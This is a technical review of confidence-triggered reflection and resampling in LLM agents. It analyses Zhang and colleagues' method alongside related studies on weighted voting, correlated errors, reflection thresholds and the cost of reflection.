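The program tried three lines of revision with two rounds each. It chose the only plan that passed the threshold, a plan with nine queries and a confidence of 0.96.

In a second task, on the incomes of China's nine social strata in 2025, the planner's stated concerns included varying definitions of the strata and the middle class, and the plan's omission of differences between regions and industries. The planner moved the queries about definitions to academic search and added one on regions and industries. The remaining concern was that official figures for 2025 might not be available yet. Zhang and colleagues describe no change that addresses this, and rewriting a plan cannot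 determine whether the figures are available.

Most of the planner's other uncertainties are about the plan itself, which it can rewrite, while an agent in the kitchen or the shop is more often missing information about its surroundings.

The plans in these examples became more detailed in the ways the planner had suggested. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for these two tasks, so it is unclear whether the reports improved. Nine queries would probably find more than four would, regardless of why the planner wrote them, so simply asking for a more detailed plan might have worked as well.

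### What the explanation adds to a second attempt

Zhang and colleagues' agent completed 72.9% of ALFWorld tasks and 38.6% of WebShop tasks when it reflected but did not store its doubts. The agent that double-checked every action completed 66.4% and 33.4%. But these agents differ in more than the explanation. The first reflects only when its confidence is low and draws three samples, with up to three rounds of revision each, while the second adds a simple check at every step.

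The experiments include no condition that removes only the explanation and keeps the trigger, the samples and the rest of the reflection prompt, so the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the explanation. Extra attempts add up quickly. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) notes that three rounds of Self-Refine take seven model calls.

The closest match to the missing condition is an agent that sampled six actions from the ordinary prompt at every step and took the most common one. It completed 69.5% of ALFWorld tasks and 37.1% of WebShop tasks, compared with 63.6% and 29.3% for the ordinary agent. Most of the improvement therefore did not require an explanation. The agent that received the explanation scored a further 3.4 and 1.5 percentage points higher, or about five and two more tasks out of 140.

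Earlier research compared the content of reflections more directly. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and had them answer again whenever they were wrong. Some received only the news that their answer was wrong. Others also received one kind of reflection that they had written themselves. The table shows the share of all questions answered correctly by three of the models:

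| Content of the reflection | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 78.6% | 75.1% | 37.6% |
| Only that the answer was wrong | 82.7% | 81.3% | 48.1% |
| Keywords for the type of error | 83.2% | 80.7% | 56.4% |
| General advice | 84.0% | 82.4% | 59.1% |
| Instructions for solving the problem | 84.9% | 80.4% | 57.5% |
| Explanation of the error | 87.6% | 81.2% | 65.5% |
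| Worked solution | 92.5% | 81.8% | 60.0% |

For GPT-4, a bare retry gained 4.1 percentage points and an explanation 9.0. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the explanation added nothing to the retry.

Unlike an agent choosing its next action, these agents knew they had made a mistake and saw the correct answer while writing their reflections. Renze and Guven removed the answer from the text afterwards, but acknowledge that the explanation can still point to it indirectly. They also had the models redo only wrong answers, so no revision could make a correct answer wrong. Their results support the value of explaining a known error, but an agent with low confidence writes its explanation before anyone knows whether there is an error.

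Later evidence for feeding back explanations is weaker. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) compared similar kinds of reflection on open-ended tasks. Explanations again produced the largest average gain, but the advantage was not statistically significant in six of eight models. A bare retry did as well as instructions or keywords. In 85% of attempts after reflection, the models repeated the type of failure they were supposed to correct.

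Replacing a reflection with an irrelevant one is a cleaner test of whether its content matters. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reflect, includes such a test on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A direct retry scored 65.8%, and a reflection on the problem raised this to 73.3%. Reflections on unrelated problems scored only 66.5%, and the original reflections with their words shuffled scored 66.2%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the relevant content rather than from the extra text.

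*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a different result for small models that write code. Real feedback made no detectable difference compared with a generic substitute, and new attempts without feedback did better than repairs at the same cost. A model may need training or enough ability before it can use good criticism. Neither experiment involved an agent's doubts about its next action.

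A statement of doubt can change what a model does even when it adds no other information. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, inserted one sentence at the end of a model's reasoning, just before it chose between answering a question and calling a tool for help. The sentence stated either that the model felt confident in its answer or that it did not, and the preceding text was identical in both cases. Across nine models and two sets of questions, the rate of tool calls was a median of 20.6 percentage points higher after the statement of doubt than after the statement of confidence. For larger models, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

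The models often changed their behaviour on the wrong questions, though. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a change as appropriate if the model switched to a tool on a question it had failed without one, or switched to answering unaided on a question it had solved that way. Only 42% of changes were appropriate, about 2 percentage points more than random selection would give. A reflection prompt that opens with a low confidence score may therefore push an agent towards gathering information regardless of what its explanation contains. That would help an agent that is still searching for an object but harm one that has already found what it needs.

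The response to a doubt may also matter more than the description of it. Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, tested this on 310 forecasts of whether armed conflicts would escalate, using Llama-3.3-70B and the same evidence in every condition:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Single forecast | 0.278 |
| Free reflection | 0.297 |
| Reflection with five diagnostic questions | 0.296 |
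| Doubt classified by type, same response to every type | 0.304 |
| Type assigned at random, different response to each | 0.338 |
| Doubt classified by type, different response to each | 0.379 |

The responses included comparing sources one by one and giving more weight to recent evidence. Classifying the doubt barely helped unless it led to a different response. Assigning types at random still produced about half the gain over ordinary reflection, and the difference between random and diagnosed types was not statistically significant. The scores are also low. Only the last method beats always predicting escalation, which would give an F1 of 0.35 because 21% of the conflicts escalated.

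Zhang and colleagues' reflection prompt gives the same instruction for every doubt, so the model has to find a suitable response itself. In the lamp task, it found one only on its third reflection.

### How strongly to ask for a change

A reflection prompt can encourage a model to replace its answer or to keep it. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Tianzhu Zhang, 2026) compared five instructions on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a given passage. Eleven models each revised the same initial answers under every instruction. The neutral instruction was to check for consistency and change the answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two instructions urged the model, with increasing force, to keep its answer. The other two urged it to switch if its earlier reasoning had any plausible weakness.

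All five instructions lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, and more forceful requests to switch turned more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Reconsidering often reduced the probability that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave to the correct answer.

Asking for a "NEW" response, as Zhang and colleagues did, resembles the instructions to switch, so a more neutral wording is worth testing. But the BoolQ result may not carry over to agents. The models revised all their answers, including those they had no reason to doubt, and the prompts did not contain the models' own concerns. The models also had only the passage to work with, while an agent can look for more evidence.

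A second look can in principle improve an answer even without new evidence. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that people improved on all three tasks when they revised their answers, by 4.7% to 17.8% on average. No model improved consistently, and every model got worse on a subjective task based on film ratings, by 5.1% to 29.2%.

### Using past errors instead of the agent's doubts

An agent's explanation is of little use against a mistake that the agent has not noticed. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PreFlect*, take their criticisms from past runs instead. To collect them, they ran an agent three times on each of 100 questions and kept the 32 questions with both successes and failures. A language model compared the trajectories for each question and wrote 68 diagnoses in total. After merging these and removing one category as too specific, the researchers had three types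 of planning error:

- failing to check a possible answer against every condition in the question
- relying on search summaries or misreading what a page's data cover
- persisting with a tool or approach that has already failed

Before the agent carries out a plan, a separate model call, the reflector, compares the plan with this list. It either approves the plan or names the critical errors, quotes the evidence and describes how each error would cause the task to fail. It then revises a faulty plan using examples of past runs that made or avoided the same error. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' prompt, this procedure explicitly allows the original plan to stand. The agent can also request a new plan when it gets stuck, which the reflector also checks.

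In one task, the agent had to find the meaning of a symbol in the banner of a website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to retrieve an archived image of the banner. The reflector flagged that the agent's tool for visiting pages could not retrieve images. The agent then planned to read the text of the archived page instead, which led to a glossary of the symbols and the correct answer.

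Wang and colleagues tested the method on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. These are the results for GPT-4.1 on 165 tasks:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 46.1% |
| Self-Refine | 49.7% |
| PreFlect without the list of errors | 50.3% |
| PreFlect without replanning during the task | 51.5% |
| Full PreFlect | 58.2% |

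The version without the list still reflects on its plans and can request new ones. Zhang and colleagues' experiments had no such control. Comparing the full method with this version suggests that specific criticism contributes more than reflection alone. The difference of 7.9 percentage points corresponds to 13 tasks, so its size is uncertain. The full method cost about 18% more to run than the ordinary agent.

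The list also seems to apply to models other than the one whose runs it was based on. Wang and colleagues compiled it from runs with GPT-4.1, and when they reused it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full method raised the success rate from 50.3% to 59.4%.

The reflector reported critical errors in 74% of the plans it reviewed, almost all involving unchecked conditions or unsuitable tools. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of these objections were correct. A reflector given a short list of common errors may also report them in sound plans, just as an agent told to reconsider may express doubt about a correct choice.

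## Resampling actions and choosing among them

The third premise is that resampling yields a better action and that the program can recognise it without knowing the correct answer. Recognising it is harder. Suppose an agent has two plausible actions, and each sample is right with probability 0.4. At least one of three samples is right 78% of the time, but a majority vote among them is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than taking a single sample.

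### From three samples to one action

When the stated confidence is below the threshold, the program that Zhang and colleagues describe discards the proposed action and finds a replacement:

1. It sends the reflection prompt to the model three times in parallel, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. If the confidence in a response is still below the threshold, the model criticises and revises that response, for up to three rounds.
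3. The program groups equivalent actions together.
4. It scores each distinct action by a vote weighted by confidence, and executes the winner.

The original action isn't counted as a vote, although a sample may propose it again. If no response reaches the threshold, a single step takes nine or twelve reflection calls, depending on whether the first response counts as a round. The paper's pseudocode omits the rounds of revision, so implementing it would produce a simpler method.

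The agent stops revising once its stated confidence reaches a threshold. In tests with four thresholds, Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rose in 92% to 99% of reflections. The rise was often larger in tasks that the agent went on to fail. Reflection therefore raises nearly all the scores before they enter the vote, whether the actions are good or bad.

For the household and shopping tasks, the program treats two actions as equivalent if their text matches, ignoring capitalization and trailing spaces. Research plans can express the same idea in different words, so the program either prompts the model to judge whether two plans follow the same basic strategy or imposes a fixed format that lets it compare their text.

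### The confidence-weighted vote

The score of an action a is the sum of the confidences of the samples that chose it, divided by the number of samples N:

S(a) = (1/N) × Σ confidence of the samples that chose a

This equals the share of samples that chose the action multiplied by their average confidence. Suppose two samples choose action A, with confidences of 0.90 and 0.60, and one chooses action B with 0.95:

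| Action | Share of samples | Average confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

The vote selects A, whereas picking the single most confident sample would select B.

With only three samples, the formula usually picks the majority action if there is one and the most confident sample's action otherwise. When two samples agree, the third can win only if its confidence exceeds the sum of theirs. Since no confidence is above 1, at least one of the two would have to be below 0.5. In the desk lamp task, the lowest confidence listed for the agent with reflection was 0.7. When all three samples differ, each score is a third of the sample's confidence, so the sample with the highest confidence wins.

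At the turning point of the desk lamp task, the samples proposed the desk, a side table and a shelf, so no option had a majority. The shelf won with a confidence of 0.85, which is a vote score of only 0.28. Zhang and colleagues label the desk option "redundant", but the formula does not measure redundancy, so the choice must have come from the stated confidences. Every confidence in that task is a multiple of 0.05, which makes ties likely, and the formula does not break them.

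Matching actions by their text can also split a vote. Suppose the stated confidence had been 0.80 in the samples for the side table and the shelf, and 0.85 in the one for the desk. Two of the three actions would have been to look elsewhere, but the program would have counted all three as different and examined the desk again.

### Loading the full history

An agent with a five-step history loads its full history if reflection gives a weak result. The paper's main text and appendix define a weak result differently.

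In the main text, the program compares the winning vote score with the threshold. An action chosen by two of three samples can score at most 0.67, so a score can reach a threshold of 0.8 only if all three samples agree and their average confidence is at least 0.8. Any disagreement, even between two good actions, would load the full history. In the appendix, the program instead compares the best candidate's own confidence with the threshold, and repeats the reflection once if that confidence is below the threshold.

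The published results fit the appendix better. In the research task on Japan's elderly consumers, the three lines of revision ended with confidences of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.96, and the threshold was 0.95. Even if the program had counted all three plans as equivalent, the vote score would have been 0.943, still below the threshold. The program accepted the third plan because that plan's own confidence was 0.96.

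The reported numbers of model calls support the same conclusion. For agents that always read the full history, the number of calls matches the number of steps with reflection, so each reflection apparently counts as one call, however many samples it draws. Agents with a five-step history made extra calls, presumably for the fallback. These extra calls equal 12% of reflections at a threshold of 0.80 and 69% at 0.95. Under the test in the main text, a rate of 12% would mean that all three samples agreed in almost nine of ten reflections.

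The fallback did not fully make up for the short history. At a threshold of 0.80, agents with five steps of history completed 72.9% of tasks, compared with 87.1% for agents that always had the full history. At 0.95, where the fallback ran far more often, the figures were 88.6% and 90.0%.

### Whether confidence improves on a majority vote

Self-consistency, an older and simpler method, draws independent samples from the ordinary prompt and takes the most common answer, ignoring confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an agent that worked this way, sampling six actions at every step. The three samples in their own method are less independent because each comes from a prompt that contains the same rejected action and explanation, so a misleading explanation can skew all three.

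Several studies have compared a plain majority vote with a weighted vote, mostly on questions with a single answer. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested nine models on four sets of reasoning questions. When the models rated each response from 0 to 100, a weighted vote over 10 responses was as accurate as a plain vote over 14.4 responses on average. When both votes used 10 responses, the weighted vote was more accurate by a relative 0.4%. When the weights were instead based on the probability the model gave to its response being correct, the weighted vote matched a plain vote over 18.6 responses.

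Stated confidence produced only a small gain because it barely distinguished between answers to the same question. When one response in a pair was correct and the other incorrect, the correct one had the higher stated confidence only 56.1% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated model can have this problem. If it answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and always states those numbers, every response to a given question has the same confidence. The AUROC values for agents compare whole tasks, so they also do not show whether confidence can pick out the best of three actions at one step.

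Taubenfeld and colleagues also rescaled the confidences before the vote, weighting each response in proportion to exp(c/T), where c is its confidence and T is a parameter fitted to each model. A large T makes the weights nearly equal, which produces a plain majority vote, while a small T makes the most confident response win. In the example with actions A and B, A wins when T is 1 and B wins when T is 0.1. Without rescaling, the weighted vote over 10 responses matched a plain vote over only 12.5 responses. Zhang and colleagues' formula has no such rescaling, so a confidence of 0.95 counts for little more than one of 0.85.

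Choosing the most confident sample appears to work less well than voting. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares the options on TriviaQA trivia questions, using 16 samples from a model trained to state better confidence estimates. A plain majority vote was right on 78.6% of questions, the most confident sample on 77.8% and a weighted vote on 79.1%. At least one sample was right on 87.2%. One possible explanation, from *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026), is that correct answers cluster in a vote while errors disperse, whereas a rule that selects one response can pick a single outlier. The three-sample vote has the same weakness whenever its samples all differ, because it must then select one response.

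Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found no reliable benefit from weighting votes. The experiment tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five sets of questions, with eight samples per question. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of the rest. The weights were based on signals that included token probabilities and response length, but not a confidence stated as a number from 0 to 1.

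These results are compatible with a very small gain. Taubenfeld and colleagues averaged over many models and thousands of questions, which can reveal an improvement of 1% or less. Althoubi tested each combination separately on 83 to 500 questions, which would make an improvement that small hard to detect.

### Repeating a whole search

Confidence has proved more useful for choosing among complete attempts at a web search. In *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025), an agent searches the web, reads pages, then gives an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, without an explanation. If the score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using 500 separate questions, the program returns the answer. Otherwise it repeats the entire search, making up to ten attempts in total. If no attempt reaches the threshold, it returns the answer with the highest score.

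The three versions differ in what the next attempt receives:

- **Fresh start:** nothing from earlier attempts.
- **Summary:** the evidence found so far, promising pages that the agent has not visited, and an account of the search.
- **Answers ruled out:** a list of earlier low-confidence answers, labelled as incorrect, with an instruction not to repeat any of them unless it turns out to be right.

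Ou and colleagues tested two open-weight models from 2025 on BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, and on its Chinese counterpart. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of attempts in brackets:

| Method | gpt-oss-120b, BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, Chinese | DeepSeek-V3.1, BrowseComp | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
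| One attempt | 33.8 (1) | 38.0 (1) | 29.5 (1) | 51.1 (1) |
| Plain majority | 47.5 (10) | 50.5 (10) | 36.7 (10) | 59.9 (10) |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 52.2 (10) | 53.3 (10) | 38.7 (10) | 59.9 (10) |
| Fresh start | 52.1 (3.8) | 51.6 (2.3) | 41.3 (5.7) | 59.2 (3.4) |
| Summary | 48.7 (3.3) | 49.2 (2.1) | 40.1 (5.6) | 53.4 (3.7) |
| Answers ruled out | 54.5 (3.9) | 54.0 (2.4) | 41.8 (5.7) | 54.3 (3.7) |
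| At least one of ten correct | 70.3 | 74.7 | 68.6 | 82.0 |

Starting afresh was about as accurate as the ten-attempt votes, or better, and needed only 2.3 to 5.7 attempts on average. The weighted vote beat the plain majority by 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points in three of the four columns and tied in the fourth, a much larger advantage than it had on reasoning questions. One likely reason is that the stated confidences were more informative. Both models were badly overconfident, and at most 53% of the answers they gave a confidence of 90 to 94 were correct. But almost no answers with a confidence below 70 were correct, and those above 95 were correct more than twice as often as average.

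One task was to find a short film about a bullied high-school pupil, given details about the director's relatives and other films. In the first attempt, the agent took more than 70 steps, settled on the wrong film and stated a confidence of 82. Because 82 was below the threshold, the program started a new attempt with no information from the first. This time the agent found the right film in 18 steps and stated a confidence of 96.

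Passing on information from earlier attempts, either as a summary or as answers to rule out, had mixed results. Both versions shortened later searches, so the number of attempts overstates how much computation they used. For gpt-oss-120b, ruling out earlier answers gave the best score on both sets. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Chinese questions, it scored almost five points lower than starting afresh. That model's first answers were right 51% of the time, so its rejected answers may have included more correct ones. Summaries did worse than a fresh start in all four comparisons. Ou and colleagues warn that a summary of a wrong attempt can make the agent overconfident in the same wrong answer.

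Even the best method often failed to choose the right answer when at least one of ten attempts had produced it. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on BrowseComp, at least one attempt was correct on 68.6% of questions, but the best method answered only 41.8% correctly.

This evidence applies only partly to reflection before execution, because each new search gives the agent new observations, while three samples at one step all rely on the same ones. Like Reflexion, the method also works only where the agent can safely repeat an attempt.

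### Scoring candidates with a separate model

A program can also have another model judge the candidates, instead of having each sample state its own confidence. *Learning from Trials and Errors* (Hong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of this kind for robots, called reflective test-time planning. At each step, one model proposes several actions, sampled at a high temperature. A second model, initially a copy of the first, assesses each action in writing and scores it from 0 to 100. The robot executes the action with the highest score.

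The method also learns from results while the robot is working. After each action, a third copy describes what happened. At milestones such as leaving a room, it reassesses earlier actions in light of what followed. For example, an object may fit neatly into a compartment but take up the only space that could hold a larger one. The program uses these later judgements to train both the model that proposes actions and the model that scores them.

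The researchers tested the two parts separately on simulated household tasks and on fitting objects into a cupboard:

| Version | Household tasks completed | Objects that fit in the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 10.4% | 44.5% |
| Scoring candidates only | 12.5% | 45.2% |
| Learning from results only | 11.5% | 53.5% |
| Both | 33.7% | 60.2% |

Scoring alone added almost nothing. Hong and colleagues report that without correction from results, the scores were overconfident and inaccurate. The reflection method of Zhang and colleagues also never trains the model on outcomes, but it uses much larger models, which may judge actions better from the start.

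With learning switched on, the share of objects that fit rose from 53.0% with one candidate to 60.0% with six, then fell to 58.8% with ten. The share also depended on temperature, rising from 52.6% at 0, where repeated samples are nearly identical, to a peak of 60.0% at 1.25, then falling to 47.0% at 2, where many proposals made no sense. The full method took about three times as long per step as the version with neither part.

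### When samples share the same error

Agreement among samples is good evidence only if wrong samples tend to disagree. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied cases where wrong samples agree. They call an error self-consistent if a model gives the same wrong answer at temperature 0 and in 15 further samples at temperature 0.5. On science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

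A method that measures how much the samples differ in meaning separated inconsistent errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, around chance or below it. The models' own judgement of whether an answer was true did somewhat better on these errors, at 0.53 to 0.75. Confidence may therefore help identify errors even when the samples agree. But when all three samples are identical, the weighted vote has no other action to choose, so low confidence could at most lead the program to load the full history.

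On hard questions, most of a model's samples can agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate-level science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Reasoning at length makes errors more uniform. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with themselves, switching their reasoning on and off, and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question coincide:

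C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of those that gave answer a. If three of four wrong answers are the same, C is 0.5. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, which left fewer questions where a vote could go wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

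Shared errors also limit what additional samples can contribute. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth, where γ is the correlation between them:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

With a correlation of 0.5 between samples, three samples count as 1.5 independent votes, six count as 1.7, and no number counts as more than 2. If the model leans towards the wrong answer, more votes make a wrong result more likely. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which tests how well models check mathematical solutions, majority voting reduced one model's score on altered solutions from 76.3% to 32.0%.

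Something similar can happen when an agent has misread its history. In the kitchen example, an agent that mistakes the cup on the countertop for a mug may propose "take mug 1" in all three samples, each with high confidence. The vote would then give that action a score close to 1.

A different model may not make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding signals from a second model's internal states improved error detection for every model they tested.

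A vote among different models can still fail when many of them choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

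## Using a confidence threshold to start reflection

The fourth premise is that the trigger picks steps where revision helps more than it harms. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the threshold determines how often the agent reflects, and therefore most of the computation the method requires.

### Rules for when to reflect

With cₜ as the stated confidence at step t and τ as the threshold, the program follows this rule:

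reflect if cₜ < τ, otherwise execute the proposed action

Reflection starts only when confidence is strictly below the threshold, τ. Zhang and colleagues choose τ by testing, usually between 0.8 and 1. Their default is 0.85, but they use 0.95 for research plans. The first plans for the two research tasks on Japan and China had confidences of 0.88 and 0.90, so both would have gone ahead without revision at the default threshold.

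Without a threshold, an agent could either never reflect or reflect at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested both, using the agent that only stores its doubts and the one that double-checks every action. Hong and colleagues' method also reviews every action, and Wang and colleagues' method reviews every plan. Reflecting every time gives the agent a chance to catch mistakes it is confident about, but it takes the most computation and could change any correct action to a wrong one.

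Another rule starts reflection when the same action produces the same result several times, as Reflexion does in ALFWorld. This evidence comes from the environment, so the rule does not depend on the agent expressing doubt. But the repetition appears only after the mistake, which is too late if the mistake is a payment. A confidence threshold can stop the payment before it is made, but only if the agent expresses doubt about it.

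The agent can also decide for itself when to reflect. In *LoongReflect* (2026), reflection is one of the actions available to a search agent. If the agent concludes that its recent steps are unreliable, it can return to an earlier point, remove the later steps from its context and keep a short note on what went wrong. In *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026), the agent instead learns from experience which kind of thinking each situation calls for.

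### How often each threshold fires

Zhang and colleagues tested four thresholds on agents that always read their full history:

| Threshold | Steps with reflection | Tasks completed | Total steps | Reported model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 35.2% | 87.1% | 2,880 | 1,013 |
| 0.85 | 35.5% | 87.9% | 2,814 | 1,000 |
| 0.90 | 77.3% | 92.1% | 2,717 | 2,097 |
| 0.95 | 82.8% | 90.0% | 2,661 | 2,201 |

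The paper calls a confidence threshold of 0.90 the optimal trade-off between success and cost. At that threshold, the agent reflects on about three in four steps, although the paper says it reflects "only when necessary".

The share of steps with reflection more than doubles between thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 and hardly changes elsewhere, probably because the model tends to give round numbers. Among the steps that started reflection, the average initial confidence was 0.741 at a threshold of 0.85 and 0.807 at 0.90. If the two runs were otherwise similar, the additional steps had an average confidence of about 0.86, so many of them were probably at exactly 0.85. Because no threshold can separate steps with the same score, a developer using this model could choose between reflecting on about a third of the steps and about three quarters, with few options in between.

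The results do not establish that 0.90 is the best threshold. The difference between 87.9% and 92.1% is six tasks out of 140, or about 1.2 standard errors, and the drop at 0.95 is three tasks. The table also has no row for the same agent without reflection, so it does not show how much reflection helps at any threshold.

Neither the table nor the text also identifies the model that produced these results. The success rates are well above the 74.3% that the full method achieved in the main ALFWorld results, so the model or the settings must differ. Zhang and colleagues plot changes in confidence at the same four thresholds for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, so these are the most likely candidates. GPT-5.1's stated confidences were higher and closer together than GPT-4o's, so the same threshold can start reflection at very different rates in different models.

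With a higher τ, the program also needs more confidence to stop revising or to rely on a short history. With a five-step history, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 increased success from 72.9% to 82.9%, even though the share of steps with reflection fell from 46.5% to 43.3%. Extra calls, probably from loading the full history, rose from 12% to 35% of reflections. Some of the benefit may therefore come from stricter standards for accepting a revision.

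On the research tasks, scores were similar across thresholds. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that stated confidence is a robust signal that needs little tuning. But scores would also be similar if it made little difference which plans the planner revised.

### What the reported calls leave out

The reported number of calls closely matches the number of steps with reflection. At a threshold of 0.90, for example, reflection occurred in 77.3% of 2,717 steps, or about 2,100, and the table reports 2,097 calls.

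The count therefore appears to leave out the call that produces the first proposal at every step, as well as the additional samples. With three samples per reflection, the minimum is:

calls ≥ steps + 3 × reflections

This gives at least 5,814 calls (42 per task) at a threshold of 0.85 and at least 9,008 (64 per task) at 0.90. Further rounds of revision would add to both totals. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 takes at least 3,194 more calls and completes six more tasks, or over 500 calls for each additional task.

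Zhang and colleagues write that costs rise exponentially above a confidence threshold of 0.90. For agents with the full history, however, the reported calls increase sharply between 0.85 and 0.90 and then rise by only 5% between 0.90 and 0.95.

### When reflection saves time

Reflection makes each step slower but can reduce the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues express the condition for saving time overall as an inequality:

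L′ × [(1 − p)(M + E) + p(kM + E)] < L × (M + E)

Here L is the number of steps without reflection and L′ the number with it. M is the time a model call takes, E is the time the environment takes to respond, and p is the share of steps with reflection. On those steps, the model takes k times as long.

Suppose a model call takes 2 seconds and k is 3, because two rounds of reflection follow the first proposal. (The samples in each round run in parallel.) The table shows how many fewer steps the agent must take to break even, using the shares of steps with reflection at two of the thresholds:

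| Threshold | Environment responds instantly | Environment takes 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 42% fewer steps | 11% fewer steps |
| 0.90 | 61% fewer steps | 20% fewer steps |

On the ALFWorld tasks that both agents solved, the full method averaged 13.7 steps, 15% fewer than the ordinary agent's 16.2. That reduction would save time in only one of these four cases, the slow environment with a threshold of 0.85. The savings can be much larger when the ordinary agent gets stuck, as in the desk lamp task, where it took 50 steps and the full method took 10.

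### Cost per success

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a fair comparison must count the money wasted on failed attempts:

cost per success = average cost per task / success rate

The paper estimates that reflection uses about 1.4 times as many tokens in ALFWorld and raises the success rate by around 20%, and concludes that it reduces the number of tokens used per success. The paper's main results contradict this conclusion. The success rate rose from 63.6% to 74.3%, so if an ordinary attempt uses 1 unit of tokens, the agent uses 1/0.636 = 1.57 units per success without reflection and 1.4/0.743 = 1.88 units with it, which is 20% more. The agent with reflection would have to complete 89% of its tasks to use the same number of tokens per success as the agent without it.

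The factor of 1.4 may also be too low. At a threshold of 0.85, counting each reflection as a single call gives 1.36 calls per step, close to 1.4, but counting all three samples gives at least 2.07.

Reflection can still be worthwhile if failure has costs beyond computation. Suppose each failed attempt adds a cost of 2 units, perhaps because someone has to return the wrong item. With the same success rates and the factor of 1.4, the cost per success is then 2.72 units without reflection and 2.58 with it.

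### Higher thresholds for irreversible actions

A single threshold applies equally to opening a product page and paying for the product. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more uncertainty is acceptable in a search than in a final answer. They kept one threshold per task because they expected that varying it between steps would require training a separate controller.

As a future improvement, they propose to "lower τ (be more cautious)" for high-stakes actions, such as spending money, and to raise it for reversible ones. But under their own rule, lowering τ makes the agent less cautious, so high-stakes actions need a higher τ. If an agent proposes a payment with a confidence of 0.88, the payment goes through at a threshold of 0.80, but the agent reconsiders at 0.95.

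A simple calculation shows how much higher. Suppose confidence is well calibrated, a wrong action costs H, reflection costs R and it prevents a fraction q of errors without ever spoiling a correct action. Reflection is then worthwhile if (1 − c) × q × H is greater than R, which gives a threshold of:

τ = 1 − R/(qH)

If reflection costs 1 cent and prevents a quarter of errors, it is worthwhile when the agent's confidence is below 0.2 for a wrong turn that would cost 5 cents, or below 0.996 for a mistaken payment that would cost 10 dollars. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents are overconfident and reflection changes some correct actions to wrong ones.

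A developer could set such thresholds by hand for each type of action, without training anything. But even a high threshold cannot start reflection before a payment if the agent states a confidence of 1.0. When reflection does start, it raises the agent's confidence in nearly every case. For irreversible actions, a program could instead require reflection every time or ask the user to confirm.

### Reflecting with a probability

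A threshold treats a confidence of 0.84 very differently from one of 0.85. In *StepGuard*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of reflecting that falls as confidence rises. They trained small models with 3 billion parameters to navigate websites and answer questions about their content.

Confidence in this method comes from the probabilities that the model gives to the links and buttons on a page, not from a number it writes. If a page has n options and option i has probability pᵢ, then:

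confidence = log n + Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

probability of reflecting = exp(−κ × confidence)

When all options are equally likely, confidence is zero and the agent always reflects. The probability of reflecting falls as confidence rises, and a higher κ makes it fall faster. At the default κ of 4, an agent choosing among four links with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 reflects 65% of the time. If one link has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it reflects 17% of the time.

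The formula has a weakness, because confidence also depends on the number of options. An agent equally inclined to click either of two links always reflects if they are the only links on the page. If the page has eight other links that the agent has ruled out, the agent reflects only once in 625 times, although it is just as unsure which of the two to click.

When reflection starts, the program adds one of four general prompts at random. They tell the agent to re-examine the page, avoid loops, reread the user's request or look for a faster route. During training, the model gets an extra reward if its revised action is better than its first.

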